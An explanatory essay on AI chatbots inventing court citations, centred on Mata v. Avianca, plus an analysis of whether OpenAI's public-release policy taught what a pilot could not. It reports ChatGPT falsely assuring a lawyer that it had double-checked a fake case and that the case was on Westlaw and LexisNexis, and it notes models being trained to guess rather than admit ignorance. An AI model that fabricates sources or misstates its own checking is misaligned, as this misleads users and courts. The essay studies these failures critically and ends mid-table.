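# Court citations invented by AI: a known flaw and what public release added

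## Mata v. Avianca and how a chatbot invents a court case

Since 2023, courts in dozens of countries have received legal filings that rely on decisions no court ever made. Lawyers and people representing themselves had asked an AI chatbot for cases to support an argument, and the chatbot had invented convincing ones. Judges have responded with sanctions, which can include fines, orders to pay the other side's costs, and dismissal of the case. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that one public database listed 2,334 such cases by late November 2026.

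The flaw behind these filings is called hallucination. A language model, the kind of AI system inside a chatbot, hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in any source. In court papers, hallucination takes two main forms. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist, or combines one case's name with another's reference number. A misrepresented authority is a real decision cited for a point it does not make, or credited with a quotation it does not contain.

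Researchers had described hallucination before chatbots reached the public. But one argument for deploying a model early, to the public or to customers, is that people learn to handle a flawed technology by using it. Invented citations are a good way to check that argument because courts record what went wrong and who did it. The record is especially full for *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous.

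### What a citation is for

In countries whose courts follow precedent, including the United States, England and Australia, a ruling on a point of law binds lower courts and guides other courts that later face the same point. Much of the law exists only in past opinions, the documents in which judges explain their decisions. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a legal proposition therefore cites an opinion in which a court already accepted it. The judge can look the opinion up, but courts work on the assumption that it exists. A 2025 Australian appeal judgment, excerpted in the legal journal Hearsay, quotes an English ruling that courts must be able to rely on the integrity of the people who appear before them.

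The pointer is the citation, and it works like a street address. Dingledy (2024), in *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, takes as an example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), the school segregation case, which begins on page 483 of volume 347 of a series called *United States Reports*. Lawyers call such a series a reporter. The citation at the centre of *Mata* has the same build, with one more part:

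*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

After the names of the two sides comes the volume number, 925. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which, according to Georgetown Law Library's *Case Law Research Guide*, prints opinions of the federal appeal courts from 1993 onward. The opinion should start on page 1339. "11th Cir." means the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and 2019 is the year of the decision. The court also assigns each case a docket number when it arrives, and this number appears on the opinion.

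Anyone can look up a citation like this on Google Scholar or CourtListener, a free archive of court records, and both will bring up the case if it exists. A person still has to read the case to check whether it supports the point it was cited for, because a lookup cannot establish that, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

In American federal courts, whoever signs a filing has a duty to check it. *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every filing, or the party personally if there is no lawyer. By presenting the filing, the signer certifies a belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. Being wrong about the law does not by itself break the rule, but a lawyer who keeps defending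 a filing after learning that it has no merit does break it. Lawyers often sign court papers without much thought, as Richmond (2025) remarks in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, and *Mata* is a nearly pure example.

### From 1 March to 25 May 2023

In August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued in February 2022. In January 2023, the airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. Mata's side wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy filing in May 2020 had paused that limit, since a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor. To support this, they needed an earlier case in which a court had accepted the same argument.

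The job of finding one fell to Steven Schwartz of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, who had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the sanctions ruling, trial judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructs what happened next in 51 numbered findings. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. The firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and took it for "a super search engine".

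He first asked ChatGPT for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It gave a general account of the treaty and of bankruptcy law and concluded that the limit was paused, but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied cases each time.

LoDuca filed the result on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases it cited.

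In a five-page reply on 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the decisions, and they named seven of them. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes their statement that they could not find "Varghese" by name or citation, "nor any case bearing any resemblance to it". LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, and at the later hearing he said he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get hold of, and "just never thought it could be made up".

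The judge also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies of eight decisions or have the lawsuit dismissed, and on 12 April he added a ninth, "Zicherman", which the filing had also mentioned. LoDuca obtained an extra week by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one on vacation.

The copies arrived on 25 April. Schwartz had found two of the nine decisions in his firm's database. He had gone back to ChatGPT for the text of six others, and it had generated what looked like judicial opinions, with judges, docket numbers and legal reasoning. He could not find the ninth. He attached the texts to an affidavit, a sworn statement, that he prepared for LoDuca, who read and signed it. The affidavit said the texts might be incomplete because they were "only what is made available by online database", but it did not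 name the database. The first five attachments were scans of screenshots, and Willison, a programmer who went through the filings a month later, could see the down-arrow from the ChatGPT interface in every one.

Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court the next day that they doubted the cases were authentic. On 4 May the judge called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance" and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. No one on Mata's side admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT until 25 May, twelve weeks after the filing.

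Schwartz and LoDuca testified under oath on 8 June. Judge Castel asked Schwartz whether he had tried to look at the full "Varghese" decision, and Schwartz answered, "I couldn't find it." The judge observed that he had cited it anyway. Schwartz agreed, pleading "disbelief that this website could produce completely fabricated cases". He also testified that he had known of free websites where one can look up a decision by its citation. Castel acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether Schwartz searched before the first filing on 1 March or only before he supplied the copies on 25 April. Either way, when he supplied the copies, he knew he had looked for "Varghese" and failed to find it.

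Safety researchers call this kind of error overreliance, which means trusting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants and so failing to check it. Schwartz's case is unusual because he did check at least once, then set the result aside. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces at length a declaration in which he wrote that the cases had looked authentic, down to the captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts. He had noticed that ChatGPT supplied excerpts when he asked for whole opinions, but had assumed it was selecting the relevant passages.

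### What the judge punished

On 22 June 2023 the judge ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and the firm to pay one $5,000 penalty between them. He also ordered them to send letters enclosing the ruling and the relevant papers to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of one of the six fake opinions. He did not order an apology, reasoning that "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

The sum is small because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter a repetition. The firm had already arranged training, the publicity had been severe, and Avianca had not asked for its legal costs. Had Avianca moved for sanctions, Mata's lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing. If they had not, the court could have sanctioned them for unreasonable conduct alone. Because Judge Castel raised the matter himself, the law in his circuit required bad faith, a much higher standard.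 Carelessness with a new tool does not meet it. Castel writes of Schwartz that "poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable."

The case against Schwartz rests on what he did after the warnings. He had read Avianca's reply, understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself. Yet on 25 April he handed over the texts without saying where they came from. His account to the court then changed. In May he swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing he conceded that ChatGPT had been his research, not a supplement to it. Also in May, he produced screenshots in which ChatGPT answered that "Varghese" was real, as though the program had misled him. In June he explained that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer.

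LoDuca's original signature, by contrast, did count against him, because he had made no inquiry before signing, and the judge treated no inquiry as worse than a poor one. But he too had sworn to the April affidavit without knowing whether it was true, and had lied about the vacation. Castel writes near the start of the ruling that if the two men had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first questioned the citations, "the record now would look quite different". The sanctions can fairly be read as punishment mainly for persisting after that point. Later accounts that shorten *Mata* to "lawyer fined for using ChatGPT" are wrong, and Castel opens the ruling by noting that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

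The judge also listed the harms that fake opinions cause. The other side spends time and money exposing them, and the court has less time for other cases. The client may miss out on arguments that real precedents would have supported. Judges' names appear on opinions they never wrote, and a company can be accused of things it never did. The invented "Varghese" opinion, for example, describes a real airline turning a passenger away. The judge also worried that fake opinions would make people cynical about lawyers and courts, and that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

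The fake cases were also hard to contain. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm mistakenly included three of them in their own table of authorities, then caught and corrected the error. The judge attached "Varghese" to his ruling as an exhibit, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, at first loaded the full text of the fake opinion along with the ruling and turned the citations inside it into live links. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image of it. The fix seems to have worked. By June 2026 one other court had cited "Varghese", as a warning in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer, while Lexis listed 289 citations of *Mata* itself.

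### Inside "Varghese"

"Varghese" appeared to give Mata's lawyers the ruling they needed. In the passage they quoted, an appeal court agreed that bankruptcy proceedings pause the treaty's time limit. The three judges who supposedly decided the case are real, but one of them belongs to a different court, the Fifth Circuit. The text supplied on 25 April is less convincing. It begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who was denied a seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. Anish files for one type of bankruptcy, which later becomes another type without explanation. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. Castel calls the legal analysis "gibberish", and the opinion stops without reaching a conclusion.

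The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Page 1339 of volume 925 falls in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, a 2019 D.C. Circuit ruling on a government policy that barred unaccompanied immigrant minors in federal custody from obtaining abortions.

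"Varghese" also cites precedents. The ruling lists twelve, of which six do not exist or do not exist as cited. The judge traced each one, as well as the citations of "Miller" and "Petersen", two more of the six fake cases. The table compares eight of the invented references with what the cited volumes contain.

| What ChatGPT produced | What is at that place |
|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from p. 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
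| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from p. 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, from p. 121 (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from p. 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Gen. Wire Spring v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, from p. 709 (4th Cir. 1977) |
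| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, from p. 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from p. 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC*, from p. 455 (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

All eight citations give the right year for the volume. For example, volume 738 of the second series contains decisions from 1984, and volume 772 of the third contains decisions from 2014. Four of the citations also give the right court, but none gives the right case.

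The last two rows are odder still, because cases named *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* and *In re BDC 56* exist. The real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, and the real *BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111. ChatGPT gave the correct name and volume number for both, but the wrong reporter, page, court and year. Neither real decision discusses how bankruptcy affects other lawsuits.

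"Varghese" also misrepresents real authorities, giving their names and citations correctly. It cites *In re Rimstat* on the bankruptcy point, but that case is about Rule 11 sanctions for misconduct by lawyers. "Petersen" confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as support for its conclusion.

### Predicting the next word

The pattern in these errors follows from how a language model produces text. Developers train the model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word from the words before it. To answer a question, the model estimates which words (or, often, pieces of words) are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without consulting a source at any step.

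Suppose the text so far ends with "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.,". In legal writing a number nearly always follows a case name and comma, so the model adds a likely one, 925. A reporter's abbreviation is likely next, so it adds "F.3d", then another number, 1339, and then a court and year in brackets. Each step is a sensible guess about what legal writing looks like, and the result looks like a citation because the model learned the pattern from citations. The model does not check what is on page 1339 of volume 925 at any step.

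*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, explains why this process gets some things right and others wrong. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, so a model with enough examples stops making mistakes in them. Arbitrary facts that seldom appear in the examples follow no such rules. The post compares predicting such facts to guessing a pet's birthday from a photograph, which doesn't contain the answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot three times for the title of one of their own doctoral dissertations, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

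The table above fits that account well. The volumes of a reporter appear in chronological order, so every citation of a given volume in a model's training data has the same year, or nearly. ChatGPT got this regularity right eight times out of eight. The page on which a case begins is an arbitrary fact about that one case, closer to the pet's birthday, and ChatGPT got it wrong every time. Likewise, the names in "Varghese" are plausible for a lawsuit against an airline and the judges are real, but the plot, which has to stay consistent over several pages, becomes incoherent.

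The wording of Schwartz's requests also mattered. He asked for cases in which courts had accepted his argument, but never asked whether any had. The natural continuation of such a request is a list of cases, whether or not any exist. A person who knew of none would have said so, and a language model can also give that answer, but according to OpenAI, developers have tended to train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

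Asking the chatbot to check itself runs the same process again. When Schwartz asked whether "Varghese" was a real case, ChatGPT's reply was yes. When he asked for its source, the reply contained an apology, a claim to have double-checked, and an assurance that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply in particular exasperated Willison, since the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not double-check anything. His explanation is that people who are asked "are you sure?" very often answer that yes, they have double-checked, so those words are a likely continuation of the question.

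Because a model draws on probabilities, the same request can produce different answers on different days. On 27 May 2023 Willison asked the then-current version of ChatGPT for a complete summary of "Varghese". Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and sometimes it apologized that it could find no information about the case. Because full texts were difficult to get, he suspected that the opinions supplied in April were a deliberate attempt to cover up an innocent first mistake. The ruling instead accepts that ChatGPT generated all six and finds bad faith in what the lawyers did with them.

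### Cases before the famous one

*Mata* was the first such case to attract wide attention, but it was not the first to reach a judge. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, has four entries dated before the *Mata* ruling of 22 June 2023. In the earliest, dated 14 April, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for a filing that came with a "fable" he had written with ChatGPT. That case involved no invented precedent. On 8 May the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man named Nash, who had cited "fictitious" authorities for moving his criminal case to another state. The judges thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. On 14 June a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint, which had relied on two fabricated cases, and imposed legal costs.

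The remaining entry is a civil case in Manchester, which the Law Gazette reported in May. One party's barrister argued that no precedent supported the other side. The next day the other party, who had no lawyer, presented four cases. One was invented, and the other three were real but included invented passages. The litigant admitted asking ChatGPT for cases that would prove the argument. The judge accepted that it was an honest mistake and imposed no penalty.

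These are the dates of rulings and news reports, so they don't show who filed an invented case first. Schwartz filed his on 1 March, before any of the four. Other fakes never led to a ruling. At the end of May 2023, Willison collected two accounts circulating among lawyers. In one, a partner at a large firm had received memos with fake citations from at least two junior colleagues. In the other, a lawyer described two colleagues whose opponents had filed ChatGPT briefs with invented cases that same week. One of those briefs was before a small claims judge, who was told that the cases did not exist and did not care.

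## The view that public release taught what laboratory tests could not

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already knew about hallucination. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that outside experts had raised it as a concern when they tested the more capable model GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The argument for releasing such models anyway is that a developer can know about a flaw but can learn what people will do with it only by letting them use the model.

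### Iterative deployment

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI gives a model to a small group, watches how they use it, fixes what it can and then widens access. It also uses what it learns to shape the next model. The fullest early defence of this policy is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published nine months before ChatGPT was released. By then, outside developers had been building products on GPT-3, an earlier model, for almost two years. OpenAI's staff wrote that this had given them "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment".

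Their main evidence is that OpenAI wrongly predicted how people would misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for political disinformation, so it capped the length of the texts the model could produce. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, but their purposes were much more varied, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. A pilot study then showed that the length cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also found that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models, often missed the risks it saw in practice. Many don't account for who is using the model and for what, and some are multiple-choice, although real users ask for free text.

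OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* on 5 April 2023, five weeks after LoDuca filed the brief that cited "Varghese". "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", the company wrote. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI, and that people join the debate more effectively once they have tried it. In his Senate testimony, Altman explained that no company can foresee every failure because the systems are "still human-directed", so a great deal depends on what users ask of them.

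The policy rests on the view that AI improves gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated post, OpenAI argues that each model is therefore practice for the next and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a transformative system could instead arrive in one jump, the only way to rehearse for it would be to treat today's weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI attributes its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 model that it at first held back, to that older way of thinking. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company and the first-named author of the 2022 post, disputes this history. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, as iterative deployment prescribes. If he is right, the policy has never required releasing a model to everyone at once.

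OpenAI has since kept this view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out", though not the company's only safety strategy. That July, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". In November, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, Altman told a New York conference that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *New York Times*. Less than two weeks later, he also asked for proof of safeguards before models pass agreed capability thresholds, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

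### From medical spam to fake precedents

Neither the OpenAI posts quoted here nor Altman's testimony applies the argument to legal citations. His written answers to the senators in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) are dated 22 June 2023, the day Judge Castel sanctioned Schwartz and LoDuca, and do not mention the case. Applying the argument to courts is therefore a reconstruction of what a defender of the policy could say.

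This view starts from the fact that a benchmark scores only the model. A tester can put 1,000 legal questions to a chatbot, look up every case in the answers and report how many do not exist. But an invented case does harm only when a user in a hurry files it without looking it up, and the amount of harm depends on what the other side and the judge do next. In *Mata*, the lawyers could have prevented all of the harm by looking up the cases before 1 March, and most of it by sending an honest letter in the middle of March.

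A benchmark can measure how often a model invents cases, but the number that reach court also depends on how often users check them. As a hypothetical example, suppose people ask a chatbot for precedents 100,000 times. If 30% of the answers contain an invented case, and 1% of the people who receive one file it unchecked, courts get 300 bad filings. Now suppose a better model invents cases in only 3% of its answers, but its users have come to trust it and 20% of those who receive an invented case file it unchecked. Courts then get 600 bad filings, twice as many as before, even though the model invents cases a tenth as often.

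Public release can teach something even about a known flaw, such as how many invented cases reach judges and what harm they do. Courts supply much of this information because they record what happened. OpenAI would have missed most of it on its own. The company collects answers that users flag as wrong, and these were a main source of data for making GPT-4, by its own figures, 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. But a lawyer who believes "Varghese" is a real case does not flag it. OpenAI can also monitor its services for misuse, but it sees only the conversation, not the court filing, and a user who honestly trusts a fake case is not misusing anything. Court records are also incomplete, since they include only the fakes that somebody caught.

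Release also reveals who is affected. In three of the four cases in Charlotin's database that predate the *Mata* ruling, the person who relied on invented authorities had no lawyer. A developer who worried about legal errors in 2022 would probably have pictured law firms instead. Schwartz was a lawyer, but he was working outside his usual courts. The errors also affected people who never chose to use a chatbot, such as Avianca and its lawyers.

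Public release also added pressure to act, which is distinct from knowledge. Hallucination was one of many known flaws, and before release few people outside the laboratories had a reason to prioritize it. A ruling that named two lawyers and their firm gave other law firms, judges and AI companies a reason to do so.

### What a trial with lawyers could have detected

The obvious objection is that OpenAI could have recruited some lawyers, given them ChatGPT and a realistic motion to write, and checked who handed in invented cases. The company would then have learned about the problem before any court had to deal with it. It would have known what to look for, because researchers had already published warnings.

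Whether such a trial would have worked depends on its size. Let *p* be the share of users who would file a chatbot's cases without checking them. If participants act independently, the chance of seeing this mistake at least once among *n* participants is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The trial would therefore need about 300 participants if 1 user in 100 would make the mistake, and about 3,000 if 1 in 1,000 would.

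| Share who would file unchecked | Chance that a trial of 50 sees it | Participants for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Participants to estimate the share to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99% | 29 | about 860 |
| 1 in 100 | about 40% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 5% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |

The last column is included because seeing a mistake once reveals little about how common it is. If exactly 1 of 300 participants files a fake citation, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 54. Among a million people using a chatbot for court papers, that would mean anywhere from about 80 to about 18,000 people filing fakes. To estimate the share to within a fifth of its true value, the organisers would have to see the mistake nearly a hundred times.

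The true share of lawyers who made this mistake in early 2023 is unknown, but it was probably not tiny among junior lawyers if the story Willison heard about their memos is true. If it was near 1 in 10, a trial with thirty lawyers would very likely have exposed the problem. A trial of that size would most likely have missed a mistake that 1 in 1,000 makes, though with enough users that mistake would still appear in a great many court files.

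The formula also overstates the trial's chance of revealing the mistake by assuming that the organisers notice every fake, which they will do only if they look up every case. But it understates that chance by counting each participant once, when lawyers write many briefs. If the risk applies to each filing instead of each person, 300 lawyers who write ten briefs each provide 3,000 chances to see the mistake. The extra filings help less if a few careless people make all the mistakes.

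### Limited release as an alternative

A test with three thousand participants would be very large for a laboratory study but small for a product launch. OpenAI had released models in stages before. GPT-3 and the later InstructGPT models began as private betas, and the company piloted new uses with a few customers, although its 2022 post gives no figures for either. In his written answers to the senators, Altman lists researcher access, red teaming (experts probing a model), alpha testing and larger-scale access among the sources of lessons.

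OpenAI could also reach lawyers. In his testimony, Altman mentioned Harvey, a platform that uses GPT-4 for legal research and drafting, and cited its launch partnership with the law firm Allen & Overy. The firm announced the partnership on 15 February 2023, two weeks before LoDuca filed.

The company's own example from July 2026 also supports the objection. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff found unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, but it does not show that the users have to be the general public.

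A pilot on legal citations could have been nearly harmless to clients, opponents and judges. Participants would have given their finished drafts to the organisers instead of filing them in court, and the organisers would have looked up every citation. The work is tedious, but a small team could check 3,000 drafts in a month or two.

Defenders of public release reply, with some justification, that lawyers who know reviewers will read their drafts may check more than usual, or may check less because no client is at risk. A pilot with real filings would avoid that distortion, but it would also put fake cases before judges, which would make it a small release with better record-keeping.

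Recruitment is the harder problem. A pilot at a large international firm would have excluded Schwartz, who had a limited research subscription, and everyone who asks a chatbot for legal help because they cannot afford a lawyer. If the pilot had found few mistakes among well-equipped lawyers, OpenAI might have been wrongly reassured. Admitting people at random from a waiting list would have avoided guessing whom to invite, but few of them would have been in court. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 such users rely on the chatbot for a court case, and that 1% of those cite its cases in a filing without checking them. There would be ten such filings, perhaps in ten different courts, and OpenAI would learn of them only by asking users what they did with the answers.

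These difficulties are reasons to make a pilot large, include people without lawyers and follow up on what participants filed. They do not show that an open release was the only way to learn how often people file fake cases or who they are. OpenAI already describes starting small as part of its doctrine, and Altman told the Senate that the company releases new models "cautiously and gradually" to larger and larger groups. ChatGPT's release fits that description poorly, since by Altman's own account nobody had heard of ChatGPT six months before he testified, and it was a household name by the time he did.

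A pilot puts much less pressure on companies and courts to act than public release does. A company can shelve the report of its own trial, and judges rarely write rules against a kind of filing that nobody has made. OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adjust is most convincing here, because courts and law firms had to do much of the adjusting and could hardly do it inside a company's laboratory. But the pressure came from the harm, so it counts in favour of public release only if the response it produced was worth that harm and would not have come about in a less harmful way.

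## The view that the harm was foreseeable and others paid for it

On the opposing view, public release deserves less credit for its lessons because OpenAI could have learned them from what was already published. Researchers had reported since at least 2020 that language models make things up. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta withdrew a model that invented references, and OpenAI itself described the flaw in the post that introduced ChatGPT. It released the chatbot anyway, and some of the harm fell on people like Avianca's lawyers, who had never chosen to use it.

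The case that the harm was foreseeable is stronger on some points than on others. A company can know that its models invent things without knowing that users will believe them, and it can know both without knowing how often an invented case will reach a judge. By March 2023, the warnings covered invention thoroughly and misplaced trust fairly well, but they were much weaker on how often such errors would occur in practice.

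### Research warnings in 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google had people compare computer-generated summaries of news articles with the articles themselves. The readers found that the summaries often included things the articles did not contain, even though the programs had the source text to work from. ChatGPT in early 2023 had only what it had learned in training, so nobody had reason to expect it to invent less.

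TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, asks questions on which popular belief is often wrong. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, cite its finding that GPT-3 gave high probability to false claims and that larger models did worse. This finding undercut the hope that the flaw would disappear as models grew. It is weaker evidence about fake cases, because models learn popular myths from what people have written, and no one had written about the invented case "Varghese".

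Weidinger and most of her co-authors worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Their paper, from December 2021, lists 21 risks of language models. They point out that even a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones. If its training text includes "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may well write "Leila owns a cat". The fake *Zicherman* citation in *Mata* was built around a real case name in much the same way.

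The paper marks each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated". Harm from false information "in medicine or law" counts as observed, but the only real example is medical, a test in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 encouraged a fictitious patient's suicide. The legal example is imagined and involves bad advice to a member of the public rather than a court brief. A user is wrongly advised about which drugs or weapons are legal to own and unwittingly commits a crime.

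They came closer to "Varghese" in a sample dialogue illustrating another risk. A user who keeps fighting with his wife asks what to do, and the chatbot cites "VanDjik, 2021" to claim that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases. The authors label this as fabricated information. About fifteen months later, Schwartz got a very similar made-up source, which had a name, a date and convincing detail and supported what he wanted to argue.

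Weidinger and colleagues also wrote that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because users may come to trust it too much. But they classed overreliance on human-like chatbots as an anticipated risk whose likelihood still needed study, and they said there was little research on how people interact with powerful language agents.

### Galactica's three days in public

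Meta launched Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Its researchers had trained it on some 48 million papers and other scientific texts and tested how well it cited them. *Galactica* (2022), the paper on the model, reports that the largest version named the right source for 52% of a set of machine-learning methods and datasets, and for 69% of a smaller set of concepts from other fields. When it had to supply the missing reference in a passage from a paper, it was right 37% of the time. Meta therefore knew that the model often cited the wrong source. These scores don't distinguish a real but unsuitable paper from one that does not exist.

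Scientists who tried Galactica's public demo soon found that it invented papers. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that it credited real authors with imaginary research. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found its answers "wrong or biased" in every case he tried, though they "sounded right and authoritative". The blog AI Weirdness got it to list the approved medicinal uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings. The blog mainly criticized Meta for promoting Galactica as a model that works when researchers had been warning about the same flaws for years.

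Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it."

Galactica is the best single piece of evidence that someone in the industry had already seen models fabricate citations. It is also awkward for this view, because the evidence came from a public release. A supporter of early deployment can fairly say that Meta's own tests had measured wrong references and that outsiders exposed invented ones within days. But by the same reasoning, OpenAI did not need to repeat the experiment, since Meta had just run it. Meta's experiment also did little harm, because the people who caught the fakes were experts who knew their own literature, and no client or court depended on the answers.

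OpenAI also could not assume that the problem was limited to science or to a badly trained model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues in retrospect that training on more scientific text makes a model more fluent in science without making each statement more reliable. The same should be true of training on court opinions.

### What OpenAI wrote before and after the filing

In the launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed first among the chatbot's limitations that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said this was hard to fix, partly because the training process had no source of truth to check answers against. Later in the post, it asked users for feedback on problems "that we are not already aware of". OpenAI therefore classed false answers as a known problem. But it also asked to hear about harmful outputs in ordinary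 use by people who weren't trying to break the system, a description that fits Schwartz well.

The Verge reported that ChatGPT's own web page carried a warning that the chatbot "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information". Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023), published five weeks before LoDuca filed the brief, repeated OpenAI's wording and added that the chatbot cannot tell fact from fiction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further in VentureBeat's *The hidden danger of ChatGPT and generative AI*, saying that language models are "not fit" for search, which is what Schwartz used one for.

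OpenAI published its fullest account in mid-March 2023, two weeks after the filing, in a safety analysis called a system card, attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card has separate sections on hallucination and overreliance. OpenAI connects the two by explaining that inventions can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users come to trust it in areas they know and then stop checking. OpenAI adds that users may turn to the model in fields where they lack the expertise to spot mistakes, and that GPT-4 tends to "double-down on incorrect information". Both descriptions fit what happened to Schwartz.

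The card came too late to warn him, and it describes a newer model than the one he used. The older model was worse at avoiding false statements about the world, with OpenAI scoring its latest GPT-3.5 model 19 percentage points below GPT-4. The card does not prove what OpenAI knew on 1 March. But the company had been testing GPT-4 with outside experts since August 2022, and its staff are unlikely to have formed their views on overreliance in the two weeks after LoDuca filed.

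| Date | Warning | Do models invent things? | Will users trust them too much? | How often in legal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Maynez and colleagues | Yes, in news summaries | Not studied | No figure |
| 2021 | TruthfulQA | It shows false beliefs, not invented sources | Not studied | No figure |
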